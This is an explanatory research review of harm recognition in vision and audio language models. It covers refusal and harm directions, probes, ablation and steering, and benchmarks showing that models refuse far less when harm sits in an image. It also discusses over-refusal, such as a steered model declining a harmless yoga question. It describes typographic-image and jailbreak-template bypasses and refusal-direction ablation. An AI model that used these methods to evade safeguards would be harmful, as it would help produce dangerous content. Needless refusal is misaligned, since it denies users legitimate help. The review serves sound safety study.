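# Harm recognition for image and audio inputs in multimodal language models

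## How do images and sound enter a language model, and where could it register harm?

A multimodal language model accepts images or sound as well as typed text. Vision-language models accept images, and audio language models accept sound, usually speech. Developers train both kinds, mostly with typed text, to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions on building a weapon. The same models often refuse less when the harmful content accompanies a picture, appears inside one, or is spoken. Researchers disagree about why. A harmful picture may never produce the internal signal that harmful text produces, or the signal may be present but not lead to refusal. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how a picture enters a language model and how researchers measure what happens to it inside.

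### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a handgun and types "How do I make one of these?" In the standard design, three parts handle this request. An encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A projector maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model, called the backbone, then processes the words and picture together and writes the answer. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) sets out this design formally.

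The typed half of the request takes the simpler route. The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector at every position, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately and adds its own result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

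$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and from these scores it picks the first token of the answer.

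Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba, shows how a photograph can enter a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a pretrained vision encoder that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a two-layer projector that compresses each two-by-two block of them into one vector as wide as those in the language model backbone. The backbone then processes these vectors as part of its context. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes an earlier model in the series, says the vectors go in "like the embedding of any other token". Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the activations in the backbone's first three layers.

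Sound enters in much the same way. The model in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements a second and converts it to a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands at each moment. Its encoder outputs one vector for every 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become about sixty vectors. In the small open model of *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), a two-layer projector maps such vectors to the backbone's width, and they replace placeholders in the input sequence. Some designs also supply sound in a form more like text. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) receives both continuous sound vectors and discrete audio tokens, 25 a second, from a fixed list of 6,561.

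A backbone that refuses harmful text may not respond the same way to projected image vectors. Its embedding table holds a finite set of vectors, and refusal training shaped its responses to sequences of those. A projected image vector can lie anywhere in the space, and projector training does not require it to fall near the embedding of "handgun" or any other word. The Qwen Team first trained Qwen3-VL's projector alone, with the encoder and backbone frozen, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and images of text. This kind of training rewards vectors from which the backbone can produce the right words about a picture, whether or not a picture of a handgun triggers the internal events that lead from harmful text to refusal. Later stages trained all the parts together, which can also change the backbone. Harmful multimodal examples are hard to collect, so, as D'Incà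 and colleagues point out, multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the backbone and get little safety training of their own.

There is good reason to expect harm recognition learned from text to extend to images. If the backbone can caption a photograph "a handgun on a table", the concept must be available somewhere in the same layers that process the typed word. If those layers judge harmfulness from the concept rather than the word, the model would recognize harmful pictures without extra training. The architecture allows this but does not guarantee it.

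### Added encoders and native models

Models that can process the handgun photograph differ in when their training first included images. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, distinguish two approaches. In late fusion, developers take a finished text model, attach a pretrained encoder and continue training on images and text. In early fusion, or native multimodal pretraining, they mix images into the training data from the start. LLaVA, an early and much-studied vision-language model, uses late fusion.

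"Native" has no settled meaning, however. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by architecture instead of by timing. It reserves "early fusion" for models that map every kind of input into one shared space without separate encoders. It places Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, in an intermediate class that also counts as native. By the timing test, Qwen3-VL is a late-fusion model, since its training started from a finished Qwen3 text model. Kimi K2.5 also started from a text base model, with continued pretraining on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, according to NVIDIA's documentation. For its successor, Kimi K3, Moonshot trained the vision encoder from scratch on next-token prediction, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026). Google's Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. Image patches enter the backbone after a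 single matrix multiplication with some position information and rescaling, and raw audio enters by a projection, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*.

More developers are including visual data in base training. Cheng's August 2026 survey of Chinese developers, *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*, found that the latest general-purpose models from DeepSeek and Z.ai were still mainly text-based. By November, *Youtu-VL 2.0* listed a model from each company among those trained with visual data from the base stage. One attraction is performance. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares introducing images early, midway and late in training under a fixed token budget. A small share of images from the start beat a large share added late on every visual and textual measure in the comparison.

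It is less clear whether native training also helps a model recognise harm. Concepts from pictures and words can at least form together. But native pretraining, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, computes its error only on text tokens, so pictures still matter only as far as they help to predict words. Learning from text also does not automatically carry over to pictures. Liew and colleagues estimated how much a token of plain text contributes to predicting other kinds of data, in small models of about 300 million parameters. For web documents with images between the paragraphs, a text token contributed 1.34 times as much as a token of the documents themselves. For short image captions, it contributed only about one hundredth as much as a token of the caption data (0.013). These figures do not directly measure refusal, but they make it risky to assume that what a model learns about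 harm from text will apply to pictures.

### The forms in which harm arrives

The handgun request is only one kind of harmful input. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text beside any image | A typed request for help with forging a passport, and a photograph of a beach | In the typed words |
| Neutral text beside a harmful image | "How do I make one of these?" and a photograph of a handgun | In the words and the picture taken together |
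| Typographic image | A picture of the written passport request, and a neutral typed line | In words that the encoder has to make out |
| Speech | The passport request, spoken | In the spoken words, and possibly the tone |
| Non-speech sound | A recording of an explosion, and the typed question "How could I cause this?" | In the words and the sound taken together |

Researchers call an input explicitly harmful when the typed text states the harm, and implicitly harmful when the typed text is neutral and the image carries the harm. When the passport request is paired with the beach photo, the backbone receives the same words it would otherwise refuse, so if it now answers, the image has interfered with a working refusal. The handgun question has no such refusal to interfere with, because its text is harmless until the model connects "one of these" with what the photograph shows. Typographic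 images and speech are useful in experiments because researchers can keep the words the same and change only how they enter the model.

### How researchers measure a signal inside the model

An activation is the vector that a layer holds for one input position. $h(x) \in \mathbb{R}^d$ denotes the activation for input $x$ at a chosen layer and position, where $d$ is usually in the thousands. Most studies of multimodal refusal use the last position before the answer. Attention can gather information from the whole input at that position, and the first token of the answer depends directly on the activation there.

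The simplest way to look for harm in these vectors is the difference in means. A researcher runs a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $S$ of harmless ones through the model, averages the activations of each, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_H - \mu_S = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x), \qquad r = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The unit vector $r$ is the harm direction, the line along which the two groups differ on average. $r \cdot h(x)$ measures how far along that line a request lies, and a natural dividing point is halfway between the two means, at $\tfrac{1}{2}\, r \cdot (\mu_H + \mu_S)$. If the two groups are instead requests that the model refused and those it answered, the same subtraction gives the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Researchers compare two directions using the cosine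 of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A probe is a small classifier that does the same job with learned weights. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use the common linear form

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$. A frequent score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

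Probes and projections only observe. Two further operations change the activation and let the model carry on from there:

$$\text{ablation: } h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r, \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } h' = h + k\, r.$$

Ablation removes the activation's component along $r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering shifts the activation along $r$ by an amount $k$. If refusals disappear under ablation, they depended on that direction, at least in the layers where the researcher removed it. Arditi and colleagues ablate every layer at once. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) ablate one layer at a time to find where refusals depend on the direction.

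The effect needs a measure too. One can count refusals in the finished answers, or use a finer scale, the refusal margin, which compares the scores $z_t$ that the model gives to possible first tokens. Foo and Lee define it as

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t(x)} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t(x)},$$

where $R$ holds typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry", "Unfortunately") and $C$ typical openings of a compliant answer ("Sure", "Here"). A higher $G$ means a stronger lean towards refusal. It is a lean only, since a model can begin with "Sure" and still give nothing harmful.

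Any large enough change to the activations might disturb the model, so careful studies include a random-direction control. They draw a random unit vector $u$, repeat the ablation or steering with $u$ in place of $r$, and check that little happens. This control is rather easy to pass, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives 0.012 as the cosine expected by chance in the open model OLMo-3. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and when Reblitz-Richardson drew random vectors that match this pattern, chance cosines reached 0.07. Foo and Lee likewise add a stricter control, a direction fitted between two groups of benign requests.

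For images there is one more quantity, the image-induced shift:

$$\Delta(x) = h(\text{text with image}) - h(\text{text alone}).$$

### An invented example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical model whose activations have only two coordinates, harmful typed requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 1). The difference is (4, 0), so the harm direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0), and the midpoint between the means along it is 2. A request's position along this direction is its first coordinate.

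A certain harmful request, typed without an image, sits at (3.6, 1.5). Its first coordinate is well above 2, on the harmful side. The user now sends the same words with a picture, and the activation moves to (1.4, 5.5). The shift is

$$\Delta = (1.4,\ 5.5) - (3.6,\ 1.5) = (-2.2,\ 4.0).$$

The first part of the shift, −2.2, lies along the harm direction and alone moves the request across the midpoint, from 3.6 to 1.4. It accounts for only 23 per cent of the shift, measured by squared length. The second part, 4.0, holds visual information unrelated to harm, such as colours, objects or perhaps just the presence of an image.

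Steering by $k = 2.2$ would move the request to (3.6, 5.5), back on the harmful side, without changing the visual information. The same steering would also move a harmless request across the midpoint, from (0.5, 5.0) to (2.7, 5.0), and might cause a needless refusal. Ablation would set the first coordinate of every request to zero, so that coordinate would no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

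The example makes the method look better than it is. Real groups overlap. A random direction in a plane will often lie close to (1, 0), so the random-direction control would mean little here. More importantly, the researcher chose the midpoint as the dividing line, and the model may not start or stop refusing there.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In the plane, the model should refuse any request on the harmful side. Researchers first used text to study whether being on that side and being refused are the same thing inside a real model. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at the formatting tokens between the end of the user's words and the start of the answer. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating a single direction found this way made refusals of harmful instructions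 rare. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions; for example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

That direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. A well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the two properties nearly always occur together in its activations, and a difference in means cannot separate them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful, with accepted harmful instructions close to other harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they were grouped by what the model was about to do, with accepted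 harmful instructions close to other accepted ones.

The steering experiments give better evidence than the geometry that the harm and refusal directions differ in function, since the geometric difference could simply reflect the different positions they come from. Pushing along either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This reversed the usual link between harm and a reluctant-sounding reply. Steering a harmless instruction along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", so the models had become readier to refuse without judging the instruction harmful.

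Work from 2026 supports the distinction between harm and refusal directions, and finds that it varies with depth in the network. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions were closest around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and almost perpendicular near the end of the network, with a similar structure in all five model families examined. Text attacks also differed in which signal they affected. Asking the model to play a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, rewording the request lowered the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code lowered both. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise reports only weak similarity between the two kinds of direction over longer conversations. It calls them "partially distinct", and the evidence so far supports little more than that.

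The harmfulness and refusal signals also seem to have different origins. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve detection. In all 18 pairs, however, the MLPs pushed harmful requests towards refusal words more strongly after post-training, and much of that push moved into the last quarter of the layers. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, the chat model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model. If the same pattern holds for images, native pretraining could well teach a model to recognise a harmful image, but refusal would still depend on what post-training covered.

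Most studies of images and sound read activations at the last position before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by the model's behaviour. A "harm direction" taken from that position may therefore reflect a good deal of refusal. Foo and Lee say this of their own direction, which they call "refusal-linked".

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A high probe score shows that an activation contains information about harm, but it doesn't show whether any later layer uses that information.

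In the text model OLMo-3, a probe reads moral content with perfect accuracy at every stage of training, but refusals do not draw on all of it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by exchanging parts of the activations between matched requests. Exchanging more of the moral content changed moral judgements more, but exchanging more than a single harm direction had no further effect on refusals. About three-quarters of the effect on refusals came from outside the moral content. This causal test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a comparable check on Llama suggested that its refusals do draw on broader moral content. In an audio language model, Foo and Lee found harm almost perfectly readable at layer 8, but ablation there moved the refusal margin only about a seventieth as far as at layer 16.

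Ablation can also miss a direction that the model uses. If removing a direction at one layer changes nothing, later layers may have restored the missing information, or other directions may have carried it too. An ablation with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one with an effect that removing random directions doesn't reproduce.

For the photograph of the handgun, refusal could fail at several points, and each calls for a different test. The encoder or projector may lose the information that identifies the gun, in which case the model cannot name it when asked. That information may reach the backbone without moving the activation along the harm direction. The model then describes the gun correctly, but a probe trained on text classifies the request as harmless. Or the activation may move as it would for a harmful typed request, and the later layers still produce an answer. The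 probe then classifies the request correctly, and only an intervention on the activations can show why the model did not refuse.

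## How much less often do models refuse harm that arrives in an image?

The most direct test is to give a model the same harmful request twice, once typed in full and once with the harmful part in an image, and compare the refusal rates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MMALIGNER* with 972 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark that supplies both versions.

| Model | Refusal rate, typed (%) | Refusal rate, with image (%) | Fall (points) | Share of refusals lost |
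|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 | 99% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 | 32% |

All six models refused less often when the harm was in the image. LLaVA-1.5's refusals fell from about 404 to 6. Falls in percentage points are hard to compare because LLaVA-NeXT refused only 30 per cent of the typed requests, so its rate could not fall as far as Qwen2.5-VL's. The last column therefore divides each fall by the model's refusal rate for typed requests.

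### What the figures count

In the paper's printed examples, the text typed alongside the image is neutral. One prompt begins "The bottom of the image shows a phrase of an activity" and asks for detailed steps. The image shows a security camera on a wall and the words "install hidden cameras in private spaces". This is an implicitly harmful input, and most of the harm is in the words drawn in the image, with a picture on the same theme. The results may not carry over to a photograph without words, like the handgun, or to a harmful typed request beside an unrelated picture. Adding an unrelated picture can even increase refusals. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that three open models refused more harmful typed requests when a blank image came with them.

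LLaVA-1.5 refused 42 per cent of the typed requests in MM-SafetyBench, compared with 86 per cent of those in AdvBench and 95 per cent of those in HEx-PHI, two other collections of harmful instructions. Many MM-SafetyBench requests are probably borderline for a model, so a small disturbance is enough to stop it refusing. The gap between typed and image requests might be smaller for blunter requests.

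Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged which answers were refusals. Zhang and colleagues told it to count cautions, generic information and bare descriptions of the image as refusals, as well as explicit ones such as "I can't help with that". Bare descriptions can occur only when the request includes an image, so a narrower definition would probably widen the gap between typed and image requests.

A model can give a harmless answer without refusing. Zhang and colleagues also ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on the answers to 772 of the image versions. It rated 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's answers harmless, though the model had refused far less often, and 61 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the rise in harmful answers, unless the classifier missed many of them.

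More seriously, the paper gives two conflicting sets of refusal rates for the image versions. The second set covers those 772 requests, again with no defence added, and the rates are 25.39 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, 29.15 for LLaVA-NeXT, 36.53 for Qwen2.5-VL and 61.25 for Llama-3.2-Vision. The two sets cannot describe the same answers under the same rule, because the first allows LLaVA-1.5 six refusals among all 972 requests and the second implies 196 among 772 of them. The paper does not explain the difference. Measured against the typed rates in the table, the second set would shrink LLaVA-NeXT's fall to about 1 point and increase Qwen2.5-VL's to 45. All four models would still refuse less often with images, but the size of each fall is uncertain. The paper gives only one set of figures for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

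### Does the image version say the same thing?

Zhang and colleagues made two checks and concluded that the models understood the requests in the images but failed to refuse them. The gap in refusals would mean little if the models had missed the requests. For example, "Install hidden cameras in private spaces" is clear when typed but may be hard to read as a caption under a photograph, and a model that misses the caption has nothing to refuse.

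The first check used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request shared the same intent. The two models classified 97 and 98 per cent of the harmful pairs as matching. According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, however, they received the full typed request but only the typed half of the image version. Nobody can tell from "the bottom of the image shows a phrase" what the phrase is about. The results therefore show at most that the two sentences ask for the same kind of help, and provide little evidence of how clearly the image supplies the harmful part.

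The second check is better because it is based on what the models wrote. GPT-5.4-mini read answers in which the four open models had not refused the image version, and compared each with the original typed request. It classified each answer as fully addressing the request, partly addressing it, or off-topic.

| Model | Fully addressed (%) | Partly addressed (%) | Off-topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
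| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.19 | 11.86 | 16.10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 25.00 | 68.75 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 69.77 | 27.91 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 79.76 | 15.48 | 4.76 |

The first two columns add up to between 83 and 98 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues call the rate at which the models recognised the intent. A model that writes a guide to installing hidden cameras has plainly read the words, so failure to see the content is not a good explanation for most of these answers.

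The check is weaker for LLaVA-NeXT, where most of the total comes from partial answers. A partial answer may only touch on the topic, for example by describing the camera and making general remarks. The percentages also do not fit all 933 requests that LLaVA-NeXT left unrefused in the first table, since exactly a quarter of 933 is not a whole number. The judge probably read only a sample, and LLaVA-NeXT's three figures would fit one as small as sixteen answers. There is no breakdown of unrefused answers for GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3-Flash.

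Even a perfect score would leave two explanations open. The models may have read the words without registering them as harmful, or the images may have shifted harmful requests away from the region where the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation, but they base it on activations, not on these answers.

The other possibility is that refusals fall because the request is worded indirectly, which could happen in plain text too. In the image version, the model has to find a phrase, work out what "this activity" refers to and then carry out the instruction. A suitable control would present the neutral line as text, with the phrase typed on a separate line below it. If refusals fell just as far, the indirection would be responsible. *MMALIGNER* has no such condition, so its gap is best read as the combined effect of moving the harm into an image and referring to it indirectly.

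The paired method also covers only harm that someone could type, and no control can remove that limit. Zhang and colleagues leave out harm that exists only in the picture, such as sexually explicit images, on the grounds that a backbone never trained to refuse something has no refusal to recover. Such images have no typed version to serve as a baseline, so there can be no gap between text and image refusal rates for them.

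### Newer and larger models

The two LLaVA models lost nearly all their refusals and the two closed models lost about a third. This difference does not clearly show progress, because Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model from 2024, lost 35 per cent, barely more than GPT-5.4-mini. The six models also differ in size, developer, backbone and safety training, and the comparison does not include a small and a large model of the same family. The gap was not confined to early open models, since in GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash a net of more than a fifth of all the requests tested went from refused to answered when the harm moved into the image.

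Neither of those is its developer's strongest model, and Zhang and colleagues tested nothing from the GPT-6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports how often Astra responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on requests involving hate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

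This is evidence of improvement on image inputs, but the gap between images and text could have stayed the same. Astra also matched or beat its predecessor in OpenAI's other safety tests, so safety on typed requests may have risen by as much. The vision section describes no typed version of the same requests. OpenAI does publish results on difficult conversations drawn from real use, but those are different requests, so the difference between the two scores would mostly reflect how much harder one set is than the other.

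The measure also differs, because OpenAI scores safe completion, meaning that the response contains nothing its policies disallow. A model can achieve this by refusing, or by answering only the harmless part of a request. As developers train models to give such partial answers, refusal rates can fall without any increase in harm. GPT-5.4-mini's 26-point fall could include some of these answers, although the broad definition of refusal should have counted many of them as refusals.

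Independent testing of other recent models has the same limitation. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers text and vision-language inputs, among others. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 had the highest safe rate on the vision-language benchmarks, at 92.14 per cent. The models did well when a text and an image that each looked harmless became harmful in combination. They did much worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, where scores fell as low as 44 per cent. The page also describes models giving dangerous practical detail in the form of neutral analysis of an image. A high average can evidently hide large differences between kinds of image, but a safe rate on images alone cannot show how much less safe a model is with images than with text.

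The form of the input may matter as much as the age of the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the open models on FigStep, a set of typographic images. Llama-3.2-Vision refused 4.55 per cent of these, but 96 per cent of a different set that uses a written template meant to get past refusal. The FigStep rates rise in steps of about 4.5 points, which suggests that the test used only 22 images, so 4.55 per cent is probably a single refusal. The two sets also contain different requests, but the contrast is large enough that it would be unwise to quote one refusal rate for all images.

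### Refusing to describe harmful words

A model could close the gap by refusing every image with something alarming in it, but it would also block harmless uses, such as asking for a description of a threatening note. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) measured these mistaken refusals in 18 vision-language models from 2024 and 2025. They drew 1,200 harmful instructions as images, spread evenly over 12 kinds of harm, and made a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful terms, changing "How to make a bomb?" to something like "How to make a cake?" The typed request was always "Describe the image."

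Ren and colleagues wanted a safe completion here, in which the model describes the image, warns about the harmful content and does not pass on its details. They regard a plain refusal as over-refusal, since the user has asked only for a description, but repeating the harmful text without comment is not ideal either. Six of the 18 models show the range of results.

| Model | Refusal rate, harmless words (%) | Refusal rate, harmful words (%) | Safe completion, harmful words (%) |
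|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 0.1 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 | 0.7 |

Models rarely refused the harmless images, and only Llama-4-Scout refused more than 2 per cent of them, at 12.7 per cent. With harmful words, refusal rates ranged from 2.8 to 70.4 per cent, and most models usually just described the image. GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate of safe completion, at 12.9 per cent.

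The human baseline in the same study scores 100 per cent on both refusal and safe completion, so a response that describes the image and warns about it evidently counts as both. On that reading, nearly all of GPT-5-Nano's refusals were the behaviour that Ren and colleagues wanted, while almost none of GPT-4.1's were. The raw refusal rate would therefore overstate how often GPT-5-Nano erred.

These results also show that harm in an image can lead a model to refuse. GPT-4.1 received the same typed request and the same style of image in both conditions, but it refused 0.6 per cent of the harmless instructions and 70.4 per cent of the harmful ones, so the meaning of the drawn words must have made the difference. GPT-5 had a low refusal rate, but it may still have recognised the harm and reasonably treated describing a dangerous question as much less harmful than answering it.

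Model size had no consistent effect on refusal rates. When asked to describe harmful words, the largest Qwen-2.5-VL model refused 7.6 per cent of the time and the smallest 20.9 per cent. Among the Llama-3.2 models, the larger one refused more often, at 35.7 per cent compared with 7.0 per cent for the smaller. The main results don't include a typed version of the harmful instructions, so they cannot show whether the gap between images and text grows or shrinks with size.

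Refusals of harmless inputs also matter for interpreting the first gap. A model might refuse harmful requests less often because images make it less ready to refuse anything, or because they make it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If refusals of harmless requests fell too, that would favour the first explanation. But on a small set of harmless images, three of the four open models in *MMALIGNER* refused none and Llama-3.2-Vision refused 1.67 per cent, and rates that close to zero can hardly fall. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a measure that still varies when the model answers everything, such as how far each request lies along the harm direction.

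## Does adding an image move a harmful request towards the safe side?

A model may refuse a harmful request as text but answer it when an image is added. According to the shift account, this happens because the image moves the request's activation out of the region where the backbone refuses and towards the region that harmless requests occupy. The evidence for this account dates from October 2024 to August 2026, and the earlier studies support a weaker claim than the later ones.

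### Image inputs occupy a different region

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) expected images and text to end up in different regions of activation space because the encoder and the backbone are trained separately. They also expected refusal to work poorly outside the region where the backbone had learned it. They tested three models that share the Vicuna backbone, mainly on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless image that isn't needed to understand the request. The table shows the percentage of responses that another model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified as unsafe.

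| Model | Request alone | With a caption of the image | With the image | With a blank image | With a noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.91 | 5.52 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.68 | 1.25 | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 5.32 | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 |

The harm is in the typed text, so the models cannot have missed it by misreading an image. The effect was smaller on 330 written jailbreak prompts, where adding an image raised the 7B model's unsafe rate from 12.73 to 21.52 per cent.

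Liu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the top layer's activations at the last position to find the directions along which they varied most. When they plotted the inputs on the first two directions, those with an image and those without one formed clearly separate groups in all three models, and the separation was clearest on VLSafe.

The plots show that an image changes the activations, but they include only harmful requests. Without harmless requests for comparison, we cannot tell whether the image inputs moved towards the safe side or in an unrelated direction. It is also hard to identify a cause from the top layer, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that activation. The models refused most requests in one group and answered many in the other, so part of the separation may only reflect whether the reply is about to begin with "Sorry".

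### Where refusal of harmful text begins

In the same month, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layers where refusal starts. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, gore and pornography, and used a vision-language model to caption each one. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic reply for 86.9 per cent of the gun captions but only 5.7 per cent of the gun images. Its text backbone scored 86.4 per cent on the same captions, so learning to process images had not damaged its refusal of text. LLaVA-1.6 and InstructBLIP refused text less often than Qwen-VL-Chat. On every theme, each of the three models scored within three points of its backbone on captions and below 6 per cent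 on images.

The task tests whether content that triggers a refusal as text also triggers one as an image. It is a strange test of safety, since refusing to describe a glass of beer protects nobody, and Ren and colleagues would count such a refusal as over-refusal.

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues used the matrix $W$ that turns the final activation into a score for each word. They applied it early, to the last-position activation $h_j$ at every layer $j$, and measured how much each word $x$ had gained since the layer before:

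$$P_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_j)_x, \qquad D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}.$$

By this definition, refusal begins at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" or "apologize" has the largest gain of any word in the vocabulary. If no layer qualifies, the method does not identify a starting layer. The prompt included an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." to toxic input, so the method locates the layer where an instructed judgement turns into a refusal word. Refusal without that instruction might start at a different layer.

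For text, two results support the layers that the method picked out. The last position attended most to the harmful words in the caption at those layers. When Xu and colleagues blocked that attention five layers at a time, refusals also fell most there. Harmful words evidently affect refusal at these layers, and the next question was whether images supply the same information there.

Xu and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions of an image, did the same for its caption, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. At the layers where refusal begins, this similarity was well below the similarity that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, assigned to the same pairs. They concluded that these layers do not capture the meaning of an image as they capture the meaning of text, and therefore assess its toxicity incorrectly.

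The cosine similarity is weak evidence for that conclusion. CLIP is trained to give matching image-text pairs high similarity, so its scores are a poor baseline for a backbone without that training. A low overall cosine also doesn't show where the activations lie along the harm direction. In the invented two-dimensional example, the image added 4.0 units of visual information unrelated to harm, which by itself would make the image and text activations dissimilar even if they had the same harm coordinate.

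Their intervention is more informative. At layer $j$, they added the average activation of the caption's $m$ tokens, $T_j^1, \dots, T_j^m$, to the activation $I_j^k$ at every image position $k$:

$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} T_j^i.$$

Models avoided toxic replies to images much more often when Xu and colleagues added a vector taken from a caption to the image positions, especially at the layers where refusal of text begins. The backbone can therefore still refuse with an image present if the image positions carry the right signal. But the caption may well mention the harmful content, such as a gun, so the model might be reacting to the caption's content rather than to a better-aligned image. Adding the average activation of a harmless caption would have helped to separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues later built a training method that aligns images and captions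 more closely.

### Which way the image moves a request

The evidence from 2024 did not compare harmful and harmless requests with and without an image, which is the most important comparison for testing the shift account. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) plots all four groups for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The harmful and harmless requests were largely distinct without an image but overlapped much more with a blank one. Of 100 harmful instructions, 15 produced harmful answers without an image and 34 did with the blank image.

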